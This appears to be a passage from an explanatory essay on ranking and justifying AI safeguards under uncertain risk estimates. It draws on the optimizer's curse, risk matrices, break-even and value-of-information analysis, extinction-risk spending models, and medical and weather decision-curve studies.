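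Two options are less likely to swap ranks if their estimates share part of their error. Suppose errors are a factor of 10 and the options differ tenfold. If 90% of the error variance is common to both estimates, the chance of a swap falls from 24% to about 1%. Using the same experts and assumptions for every option can therefore improve a ranking even if it makes no individual estimate more accurate.

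With a longer list, a ranking error matters only if it changes which safeguards the developer buys. If a developer can afford the best five of ten equally priced safeguards, it loses nothing by confusing the first with the fourth, since it buys both anyway, but if it confuses the fourth with the seventh, it buys the weaker safeguard and ends up with less protection.

### The optimizer's curse

The top-ranked option is more likely than the others to be overestimated, because an overestimate helps put it at the top. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that all have a true value of zero. The estimates are right on average and have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, even though the option it belongs to is worth zero.

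The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because which option ranks first then depends less on estimation error. In corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At two standard deviations, these figures are 92% and 0.21.

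Longer lists make the problem worse. If 30 options are equally good, the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high on average. If estimates of safeguards' value have errors of a factor of 3, the top-ranked of three equally good safeguards will typically look 2.5 times as valuable as it is, and the top-ranked of 30 will look more than nine times as valuable.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate of what the decision will achieve, not a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice.

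A developer may need to know how much risk the best safeguard removes, as well as which safeguard is best. Suppose a model's risk is 0.15%, the limit is 0.1%, and the best of three safeguards seems to remove 0.07 percentage points. The remaining risk appears to be 0.08%, so the developer releases the model. If the estimate of the safeguard's effect is 2.5 times the true value, the safeguard removes only 0.028 points and the remaining risk is about 0.12%, above the limit. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between options tested in experiments, shows that the best way to correct the estimates depends on whether the aim is to pick the right option or to estimate its value.

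When some estimates are noisier than others, correcting for the optimizer's curse can also change their order. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the typical value for options of that kind, and moves noisier estimates further. Suppose safeguards at a certain price typically avert $10 million of expected loss, and one standard deviation in their true values is a factor of 3. A well-studied safeguard is estimated to avert $30 million, with an error of a factor of 2, and a new one $60 million, with an error of a factor of 10. After the adjustment, the expected values are $26 million for the well-studied safeguard and $23 million for the new one, so the well-studied one ranks slightly higher. This result depends on the assumption about typical safeguards, which is a judgment when there are few past cases.

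### Risk matrices

Many organizations rank risks with a matrix, a grid with frequency bands on one axis and severity bands on the other. Each cell has a rating, often a color from green for low to red for high. Touzet and colleagues describe how the UK's National Risk Register uses a matrix to compare threats ranging from pandemics to cyberattacks. For AI, Murray and colleagues cite Wisakanto and colleagues' proposal for a matrix with ten risk levels and bands that span orders of magnitude. If each band on both axes covers a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm.

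In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many pairs get the same rating even though one risk is much larger. Matrices can also rate the smaller risk higher. When more severe harms are less frequent, this can happen so often that choosing at random would be better.

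Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, use Cox's example of a matrix with four cells to show how ratings can rank risks worse than chance. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. The rating is low if both are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. Suppose frequency is always 0.75 minus severity. A harm with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 has a risk of 0.065 and a medium rating. A harm with severity 0.35 and frequency 0.4 has a risk of 0.14, more than twice as much, but a low rating. In this example, every medium harm has a risk below 0.125 and every low one has a risk above it. Anyone who uses the ratings to choose between a medium harm and a low one will therefore always prioritize the smaller risk, whereas a coin toss would pick the larger one half the time.

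AI harms partly fit this pattern, since scams are common and catastrophes are rare. But the example needs a precise relationship between frequency and severity, which real harms follow less closely. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), and risks rated low differed by up to a factor of 1,000. Even so, the matrix correctly separated low from medium risks. They found reversals only after adding invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

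Choosing the colors carefully prevents the worst errors. Cox requires at minimum that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green one. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why red and green cells therefore can never share an edge. A further condition is that a small rise in frequency and severity should never move a risk straight from green to red. With this and one other condition, a three-by-three matrix can be colored in only one way, with the left column and bottom row green, the top right cell red, and the rest yellow. But a review of the oil industry's matrices in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most of the papers it examined colored cells inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones.

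Even the consistent coloring works poorly for rare catastrophes. If the bottom row covers frequencies from zero to one third, every harm in it is green, however severe. A harm with the maximum severity of 1 and a frequency of 0.3 is therefore rated green, although its risk of 0.3 is more than twice that of a yellow harm whose severity and frequency are both 0.35. Bands on a logarithmic scale separate small probabilities better, but a single cell can then cover a wide range of risks.

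A matrix also leaves out how much a safeguard would achieve and cost. Cox concludes that a matrix's categories cannot be the basis for allocating resources effectively. Even a perfect matrix would rank the 1% risk in the opening example above the 0.2% risk, so anyone following it would choose the wrong safeguard.

### What an order cannot settle

Buying safeguards from the top of a ranked list works only if each one removes the same amount of risk whatever else the developer buys. Suppose a developer can afford two of three equally priced safeguards. Two are filters against the same attacks, which would remove 0.06 and 0.05 points alone but only 0.07 together. The third is a monitor for sabotage, which would remove 0.03. A developer following the list would buy the two filters, but the better filter and the monitor would remove 0.09. One safeguard can also make another more effective. Filters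 on a model's answers remove little risk if attackers can steal the model and run it without them, so the filters may not be worth buying without better security.

When a safeguard blocks the easiest route to an attack, attackers may switch to the next easiest, so the safeguard removes less risk than the number of attacks on the old route suggests. The ranking can also go out of date, because the steps that hold attackers back change as AI improves. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for the possibility that more attackers will try when the chance of success is higher.

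Experts can judge combinations directly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, examined how well measures work both alone and together. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten safeguards have 45 possible pairs and 1,023 possible packages.

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, points out that when it is uncertain how well safeguards will work, ranking them individually also ignores whether they might fail together. For example, two safeguards might both depend on being able to read a model's reasoning. A developer that cares only about the average outcome can ignore this overlap as long as the safeguards' effects are additive. A developer that wants to avoid the worst outcomes might do better to replace one of them with a different kind of safeguard, even if it ranks lower. Cox recommends choosing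 the whole set together, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

Even with perfect probabilities, ranking safeguards against harms of different severity requires some agreement on how much worse one harm is than another. Financial losses can be compared in dollars. But if one safeguard averts ten expected deaths and another, at the same price, averts $60 million in damage, the first is better only if preventing a death is worth more than $6 million.

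An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, but it can change how much to spend in total. Suppose five safeguards cost $10 million each, and a developer estimates that they would avert $100 million, $50 million, $20 million, $8 million and $4 million of expected loss. Based on these estimates, it should buy the first three. If all the estimates are five times too high, only the first safeguard is worth more than it costs, and the second breaks even. If they are all five times too low, the developer should buy all five.

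The same is true if the aim is to bring the risk below a fixed limit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* criticizes safety policies that require certain safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, because nobody can show that those safeguards are sufficient without measuring risk. A developer could choose the best safeguards in the right order and still stop too early. The optimizer's curse makes this more likely, because the developer has probably overestimated the benefits of the safeguards it chose.

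## Cost-benefit analysis and break-even probabilities

An error shared equally by all the risk estimates does not change the ranking of safeguards, but it can reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis, because it changes the expected loss that a safeguard averts without changing the safeguard's cost. The analysis therefore requires an estimate of the size of the risk as well as its rank.

But the size doesn't always have to be accurate. The $50 million safeguard in the earlier example, which halves the probability *p* of a $1 trillion loss, breaks even when *p* is 0.01%. If specialists' estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, they disagree a hundredfold, but the safeguard is worth buying on every estimate.

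Now suppose the only way to halve the risk is to delay the release of a more valuable model, and the delay costs $5 billion in lost benefits. The delay breaks even if *p* is 1%, which is inside the specialists' range. On average, it loses $4.5 billion if *p* is 0.1% and gains $45 billion if *p* is 10%, so the range is no longer precise enough to decide whether to delay.

### Break-even analysis

If a measure costs *C* and removes a fraction *f* of the probability of a loss *L*, its break-even probability is *C*/(*f* × *L*). The table gives break-even probabilities for measures that halve the risk.

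| Measure | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million safeguard | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| $5 billion delay | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

An analyst can solve for any of the other inputs in the same way. If *p* is 0.1% and the loss is $1 trillion, the $50 million safeguard pays for itself if it removes at least 5% of the risk. A regulator who doubts that it halves the risk may still be confident that it removes 5%.

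With break-even analysis, specialists no longer have to agree on a figure for *p*, but someone still has to judge whether the risk is above 0.01%.

US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major rules since 1993, as Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees these assessments and explains how to do them in Circular A-4. OMB revised the circular in 2023, but the White House (2025) directed OMB by executive order to revoke the revision and reinstate the September 2003 version.

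Under the 2003 circular, agencies should do a formal analysis of uncertainty for rules with annual effects of more than $1 billion, with probability distributions for the important inputs. If the science is too uncertain for this, an agency may present several scenarios without saying how likely each one is. When it can't quantify an important benefit, it should do a break-even analysis, also called a threshold analysis. The circular also recommends that agencies consider more research before making a rule if uncertainty could change the conclusion.

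An agency could use this guidance to justify the $50 million safeguard, which pays for itself in every scenario from 0.1% to 10%. The guidance is less useful for deciding on the delay, which is justified in some scenarios but not others. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls the circular vague about catastrophes whose probability nobody can quantify, but adds that decision scientists have not agreed on a solution either.

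### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst can find which inputs matter most by changing them one at a time. Suppose the best guesses are a 2% risk of a $1 trillion loss, a 50% reduction in that risk from the delay, and a $5 billion cost for the delay. The delay then averts $10 billion of expected loss, for a net benefit of $5 billion.

| Input | Plausible range | Net benefit at the low end | Net benefit at the high end |
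|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the loss | 0.1% to 10% | −$4.5 billion | $45 billion |
| Share of the risk removed | 20% to 80% | −$1 billion | $11 billion |
| Size of the loss | $0.5 trillion to $2 trillion | zero | $15 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $3 billion to $8 billion | $7 billion | $2 billion |

The probability matters most to the decision. A better estimate of the cost would be of little use, because the decision is the same at every cost in the plausible range.

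Changing one input at a time can make a decision look safer than it is, because several inputs may be wrong together. At a risk of 0.1%, the $50 million safeguard averts $500 million in expected losses, so it would still be worth buying if any one input were 2.5 times too high. If the probability, the share of risk removed and the size of the loss are all 2.5 times too high, the expected benefit is almost 16 times too high. The safeguard then averts only $32 million in expected losses and isn't worth buying.

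### What a better estimate is worth

Before acting, a regulator could pay for research to improve its estimate. The value of information is how much the research improves the expected result of the decision.

Suppose the regulator thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3%. The delay loses $4 billion in the first case and gains $10 billion in the second, an average gain of $3 billion, so without more information the regulator should delay. If the regulator could learn the true risk first, it would delay only when the risk was 3%, and its average gain would rise to $5 billion, so perfect information is worth $2 billion. The same information is worth nothing for the decision about the $50 million safeguard, because the safeguard's expected benefit exceeds its cost at either level of risk.

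Real research is less reliable. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, a reassuring result still leaves a 20% chance that the risk is 3%. Delaying would then lose $1.2 billion on average, so the regulator would allow the release, and the study is worth $0.6 billion. But if the study is right only 70% of the time, delaying is still slightly better after a reassuring result. The regulator would delay whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing to this decision, even though it improves the estimate.

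Engineers have used the same method to decide how much testing a machine-learning model needs. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find flaws in X-ray images of welds. ALARP is a British safety principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning those responsible keep reducing it until the cost of going further is out of proportion to the benefit.

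The comparison covers three ways to inspect welds. In manual inspection, a person checks every image, at £350 each. In automated inspection, the model checks every image. In the hybrid approach, a person rechecks an image only if the model predicts cracking or lack of penetration (a joint that the weld metal doesn't fill). Both are more dangerous than the third type of flaw, porosity (gas bubbles in the metal). The comparison assumes that people never make mistakes, which is unrealistic but sets the hardest standard for the model. The table shows the expected cost per image, including inspection, repairs and failures.

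| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid approach is cheapest for sound welds, and manual inspection is cheapest for flawed ones because the model sometimes passes them as sound. If the three flaws are equally common, the hybrid approach is cheaper overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. A builder who expects 95% to be sound can therefore choose the hybrid approach without knowing the exact share. The mix of flaws also matters little to this choice, since the break-even point is 82.4% if every flaw is porosity and 87.2% if every flaw is cracking.

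The model made no mistakes on the 60 test images that showed lack of penetration. With so few images, the analysis still allows about a 1.6% chance that the model passes such a weld as sound. An unrepaired weld of this kind costs about £97,500 on average when it fails, so this chance adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each image.

For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no likely finding would change the choice of method. They propose to stop testing when further tests would cost more than they are worth, and to consider the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable. British law is usually stricter, since it requires safety measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a regulator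 tripled the weight of safety benefits, the break-even probability for the $5 billion delay would fall from 1% to 0.33%.

### Heavy-tailed losses

These calculations use one figure for the loss, but real losses vary. In the weld study, about a quarter of failures are major ruptures, and these account for about 60% of the average failure cost. In a heavy-tailed distribution of losses, very large losses are rare but make up much of the average.

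A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* times the minimum is *x* to the power −*a*. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. If *a* is more than 1, the average loss is *a*/(*a* − 1) times the minimum. The table shows the result for AI incidents that each cost at least $1 billion.

| Exponent *a* | Average loss | Share of all losses from the largest 1% of incidents |
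|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 billion | 10% |
| 1.5 | $3 billion | 22% |
| 1.1 | $11 billion | 66% |

A measure that costs $5 billion and is certain to prevent one incident is a bad purchase if *a* is 1.5 and a good one if *a* is 1.1. Past incidents may not show which value is right, because an estimate of *a* from 20 incidents typically has an error of about 0.3. The average of past losses is also a poor guide, because it will probably be too low until an extreme loss occurs. If *a* is 1.1, half of all incidents cost less than $1.9 billion, although the average is $11 billion.

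If *a* is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. Actual losses are finite, so the analyst has to choose a maximum, and this choice affects the answer. With an exponent of exactly 1, the average loss is about $7 billion if no incident can cost more than $1 trillion, and about $12 billion if the maximum is $100 trillion. An analyst who knows exactly how often incidents will happen can therefore still be unable to say whether preventing one is worth $10 billion.

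### How much to spend on extinction risk

Economists have also applied cost-benefit analysis to human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At this value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

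In the model, a typical person divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After a period of ten years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. With no spending, the probability of extinction is *δ*. If people spend a share *s* of GDP every year, it falls to

*δ* × (1 − *φ* + *φe*^(−*ks*)),

where *φ* is the fraction of the risk that spending could ever remove and *k* measures how well spending works. In Jones's baseline, *δ* is 1% and *φ* is one half. Spending the equivalent of one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which makes *k* about 6.9. The calculation places no value on future generations. The best *s* is the point at which a little more spending would cost as much in lost consumption as it would gain in expected years of life.

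| Risk without spending | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | zero | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

Solving the model's equation for other values gives a break-even risk of about 0.24%, below which it is best to spend nothing. A hundredfold increase in the estimated risk, from 0.1% to 10%, raises the best level of spending from nothing to about 40% of GDP.

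Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly when the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. The average depends on the range of risks, since half of the runs use a risk above 1%. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.01% would not accept that assumption.

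The recommended spending is also too high for the model's own inputs. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. This mismatch arises because the equations include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but subtract only one year's lost consumption. Counting the cost in all ten years raises the break-even risk tenfold, to about 2.4%. The best spending for a 1% risk is then zero, and a 5% risk would justify 8.3% of GDP a year.

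The result also depends on how much risk the first dollars remove, so this correction doesn't show that spending on AI safety is wasteful. The baseline assumes that spending 1% of one year's GDP removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion. If some safeguards cost far less and achieve far more, they could be worth buying even if the risk is much lower.

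Jones argued in the same interview that society should act because the risk is "there and not zero" and life is so valuable. But in his own model, the best response to a risk of 0.1% is to spend nothing. A nonzero risk justifies spending only if there is also an effective way to spend the money.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, even if future generations are not counted. This can be true even when the probability of catastrophe is very low. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A delay that cost $5 billion, or about $15 per American, and halved the risk of extinction would therefore break even if that risk were about three in a million.

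The break-even risk here is about 800 times lower than the 0.24% in Jones's model, although both calculations value a life at $10 million. They differ in the cost of reducing the risk. The delay halves the risk for $5 billion, while Jones assumes that removing a quarter of it costs a year's GDP, or about $31 trillion. A government that knew the exact probability of extinction would still need to know which cost assumption was closer to the truth.

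The losses from a delay are also uncertain, because advanced AI could raise incomes and save lives. In an earlier model, Jones found that fairly large extinction risks can be worth accepting if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends this model by letting the economy grow without AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. It also adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety, which postpones the benefits of AI without giving them up.

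### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use estimates of extinction risk in this way. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom must justify this to them without relying on controversial beliefs, and that no forecaster can justify these probabilities without such beliefs.

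Car insurers can use past accidents to justify their estimates, but extinction by AI resembles no past event. Astronomers can observe thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to estimate how often large ones happen, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and its governance. Estimates of AI extinction risk therefore rely on personal judgment, and in one long forecasting tournament some participants' estimates were at least 100 times higher than others'.

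Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other questions doesn't show which forecaster to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing that the second is worse would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

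This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%. A test of only rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If a forecaster gave 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none happened, the estimates would probably be too high, since accurate ones would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a forecaster who is good at predicting rare floods or coups may not be good at predicting what advanced AI will do, and this objection is harder to answer.

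They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. They warn that when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, and they compare the most extreme version of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

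The argument is much stronger against expensive policies than against cheap ones. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes if policymakers believe a risk is 1% when it is 0.01%. The error makes no difference for the $50 million safeguard, which breaks even at 0.01%. But at that risk, the $5 billion delay would lose almost the whole $5 billion. A $500 billion restriction that halved the chance of a $100 trillion loss would break even at 1%, but at 0.01% it would avert only $5 billion in expected losses.

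Their standard is stricter than a break-even test. If the risk is negligible, the $50 million safeguard wastes its full cost unless it has other benefits. Many safeguards do, since better security also protects a company from ordinary theft. With $40 million of such benefits, the safeguard would still fail the standard, but it would break even at a risk of only 0.002%. Its supporters would then only have to persuade the public that the chance of catastrophe is at least that high, which is much less than 1%.

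One reader objected in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That principle determines who has to justify a policy, but inaction can still be costly. If the true risk is 10%, rejecting the $5 billion delay gives up $45 billion of expected benefit.

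Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from a forecast of extinction alone. It is often unclear which safeguards the forecaster has assumed. Companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want this, so there is no obvious "without safeguards" level of risk to use as a baseline.

A policy might even increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI development would. If they are right, such restrictions are not worthwhile as a way to reduce the risk of extinction, however high that risk is. Suppose a regulator thinks the $5 billion delay is equally likely to halve the risk of the $1 trillion loss or to increase it by a quarter. On average the delay removes only an eighth of the risk, so the break-even probability rises from 1% to 4%.

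## Tests in medicine and weather forecasting

Doctors and weather forecasters can check their estimates against what happened. A hospital eventually learns which patients had cancer, and a fruit grower knows by morning whether there was a frost. Researchers in both fields have used such records to work out how good the decisions based on a set of probabilities would have been. Nobody can check estimates of AI extinction risk against past extinctions, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for keeping those estimates out of policy.

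### Net benefit

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a way to judge whether a model that estimates patients' risks would improve their treatment. The method needs only the patients' records and a threshold probability, which is the risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. A doctor willing to do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. The release decision uses the same break-even rule, but decision curve analysis doesn't require a dollar value for either mistake.

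The net benefit of a model is

*TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of patients, *t* the threshold, *TP* the number of patients above the threshold who have the disease (true positives), and *FP* the number above it who don't (false positives). The option with the highest net benefit is also the one with the lowest expected regret.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of men with high levels of PSA, a protein in the blood that can be a sign of prostate cancer. Suppose 10% of these men have a dangerous cancer, and a further test detects 40% of the cancers but also gives a positive result for 10% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, the test finds 40 of the 100 cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary biopsies offset the benefit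 of finding one cancer, so the net benefit is (40 − 90/9)/1,000, or 0.03. Finding 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies would give the same net benefit.

The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 men at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy men who test positive | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53 | 35 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | −125 | 18 | 0 |

The test is the best option at thresholds between about 7% and 31%. A doctor with a lower threshold should ignore it and biopsy everyone. A decision curve plots these figures over the range of reasonable thresholds, which shows who would benefit from the test and who would do better with a policy that needs no risk estimates.

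Ranking patients well by risk doesn't guarantee a net benefit. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every estimate by ten would leave the ranking unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and decline a biopsy. Medical researchers usually measure ranking by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random patient with the disease has a higher estimate than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that the AUC measures how well a model would perform if it were ideally calibrated, so it can overstate the reliability of the model's actual estimates.

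### When a model is worse than no model

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated groups of 500,000 patients with known true risks, then distorted the risk estimates without changing their order. The AUC, which measures only how well the estimates rank patients, stayed the same, but the net benefit always fell.

The table shows one of their settings, in which 20% of patients have the disease and the AUC is 0.76. In the low estimates, each patient's odds are the true odds divided by 2.7, so a true risk of 20% becomes about 8%. In the high estimates, they are the true odds multiplied by 2.7, so 20% becomes about 40%. The figures are again net benefit per 1,000 patients.

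| Threshold | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Correct estimates | Low estimates | High estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 0 | 126 | 103 | 117 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 77 | 48 | 48 |
| 40% | −333 | 0 | 26 | 10 | −29 |

At a threshold of 10%, a doctor using the low estimates does worse than one who treats everyone. When the threshold is below the overall disease rate, treating everyone is a fairly good policy, and a model can only improve on it by identifying patients who don't need treatment. If its estimates are too low, too many patients who need treatment don't get it. At a threshold of 40%, a doctor using the high estimates does worse than one who treats no one. At 20%, each error removes more than a third of the benefit, but either set of estimates is still much better than none.

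Using estimates that were too extreme, with low risks too low and high risks too high, could be worse than treating everyone at some thresholds and worse than treating no one at others. Estimates that were too close to the average were less useful than correct ones but never worse than having no model.

Van Calster and Vickers found the same problem in real patients. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumor, but the operation is pointless if the tissue is benign. A model built on data from 150 patients in Norway predicted benign tissue with an AUC of 0.85. When they tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, the AUC fell to 0.77 and the estimates were much too extreme. Only 27% of the Indiana patients had benign tissue, compared with 52% in Norway.

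At thresholds between 65% and 90%, using the model to decide who could avoid surgery was worse than operating on everyone. These are probably the relevant thresholds, because a surgeon would want to be fairly sure the tissue was benign before leaving it in place. Correcting the estimates with the Indiana results removed the problem, although the correction was tested on the same patients used to make it.

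In Britain, a version of the Framingham heart disease score overestimated patients' risk. About 7% of women and 9% of men developed the disease within ten years. At risk thresholds of around 20% or more, using the score to decide whom to treat was worse than treating no one.

Ranking patients by risk more accurately doesn't always make up for poor calibration. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. Using either model was better than giving a biopsy to every man with a high PSA level only if the risk threshold for a biopsy was above 30%, and few men would wait for a risk that high.

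A model can avoid this kind of failure without being right about every patient. Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015), in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, conclude that "moderate" calibration, in which stated risks match how often the disease occurs, is enough to guarantee that decisions are not harmful. Patients above the threshold then have an average risk above it, so treating them is better than not, and the reverse is true for patients below it.

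Even in medicine, it can be hard to prove that a model improves decisions. Vickers and colleagues imagine a study of 600 men with a well-calibrated model. At a threshold of 10%, the model's advantage over biopsying everyone is equivalent to avoiding nine biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer, but this falls just short of statistical significance. At 7.5%, a study would need about 12,000 men to have a reasonable chance of a significant result. At 5%, even 250,000 would probably be too few. Vickers and colleagues argue that doctors should still use the model, because doctors have to decide now and the model has the higher expected benefit, and that the uncertainty is a reason to consider further research.

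### Weather forecasts

Raeth and Ludwig, in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested whether the weather forecasts with the best standard scores also lead to the best decisions. They compared two forecasting models over Europe for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. The European weather center's IFS ENS simulates the physics of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. ArchesWeatherGen is a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Each model gave 50 possible outcomes per forecast, and their standard scores were similar.

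Raeth and Ludwig then simulated three kinds of decision. A grower decides whether to protect plants from frost, a public health agency decides whether to take measures against extreme heat, and a wind farm decides how much power to promise. The simulated decision-maker always chooses the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast. They varied the costs and critical temperatures to represent different users.

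They measured the actual loss from the decisions and also "decision calibration", a term from *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). A forecast is decision-calibrated if the loss it predicts for the chosen action matches the actual loss on average. The loss gap is the difference between the two. Decision calibration is easier to achieve than full calibration, because the forecast can be wrong in ways that don't affect the losses from the available actions.

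| Decision | Actual cost with ArchesWeatherGen, compared with IFS ENS | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|
| Frost protection for hardy plants, 15 days ahead | Up to 15% lower | Up to 19% smaller |
| Frost protection for sensitive plants, 15 days ahead | Up to 11% higher | Up to 15% larger |
| Protection from the most extreme heat, 10 days ahead | Up to 9% lower | Up to 18% smaller |
| Wind power | Slightly lower | Small differences in both directions |

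A grower of hardy plants should therefore choose one model and a grower of sensitive plants the other, although the two models have similar standard scores. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that the wind results were closer because the wind decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, as the standard scores do. The frost decision depends on accuracy within a few degrees of the temperature that kills the plants.

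The actual costs are better evidence than the cost gaps. The study calculated the gap for each forecast separately and then averaged the results, so even perfectly calibrated forecasts can have a large average gap. Suppose a grower leaves a crop unprotected when there is a 10% chance of losing $10,000. The expected cost is $1,000, and if the forecast is right, the cost also averages $1,000 over many such nights. But the cost on any one night is either zero or $10,000, so the gap is either $1,000 or $9,000, and it averages $1,800.

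Raeth and Ludwig also had to invent plausible costs for the study, because they could find no published cost functions for such decisions. They checked each model against a different reconstruction of the 2021 weather, which could account for some of the differences.

*Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, included the cost of decisions in a forecasting model's training. Ordinary training gives most weight to common conditions, regardless of how much errors in rare ones cost. At a wind farm in the North Sea, the most expensive mistakes occur when very high winds force the turbines to shut down, which happens in about 5% of observations. In and near these conditions, the new training reduced the cost of decisions by 11%, but the average cost over all conditions hardly changed. An overall average can hide an improvement in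 the rare cases that matter most. The model still needed examples of those cases to learn from.

### Predicting what a decision rule will cost

An organization may also want to predict the losses from a decision rule. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, consider a hospital that books a new patient whenever a current one is likely to leave within a few days. If the forecasts of patients' stays are wrong, the hospital will have empty beds or too many bookings.

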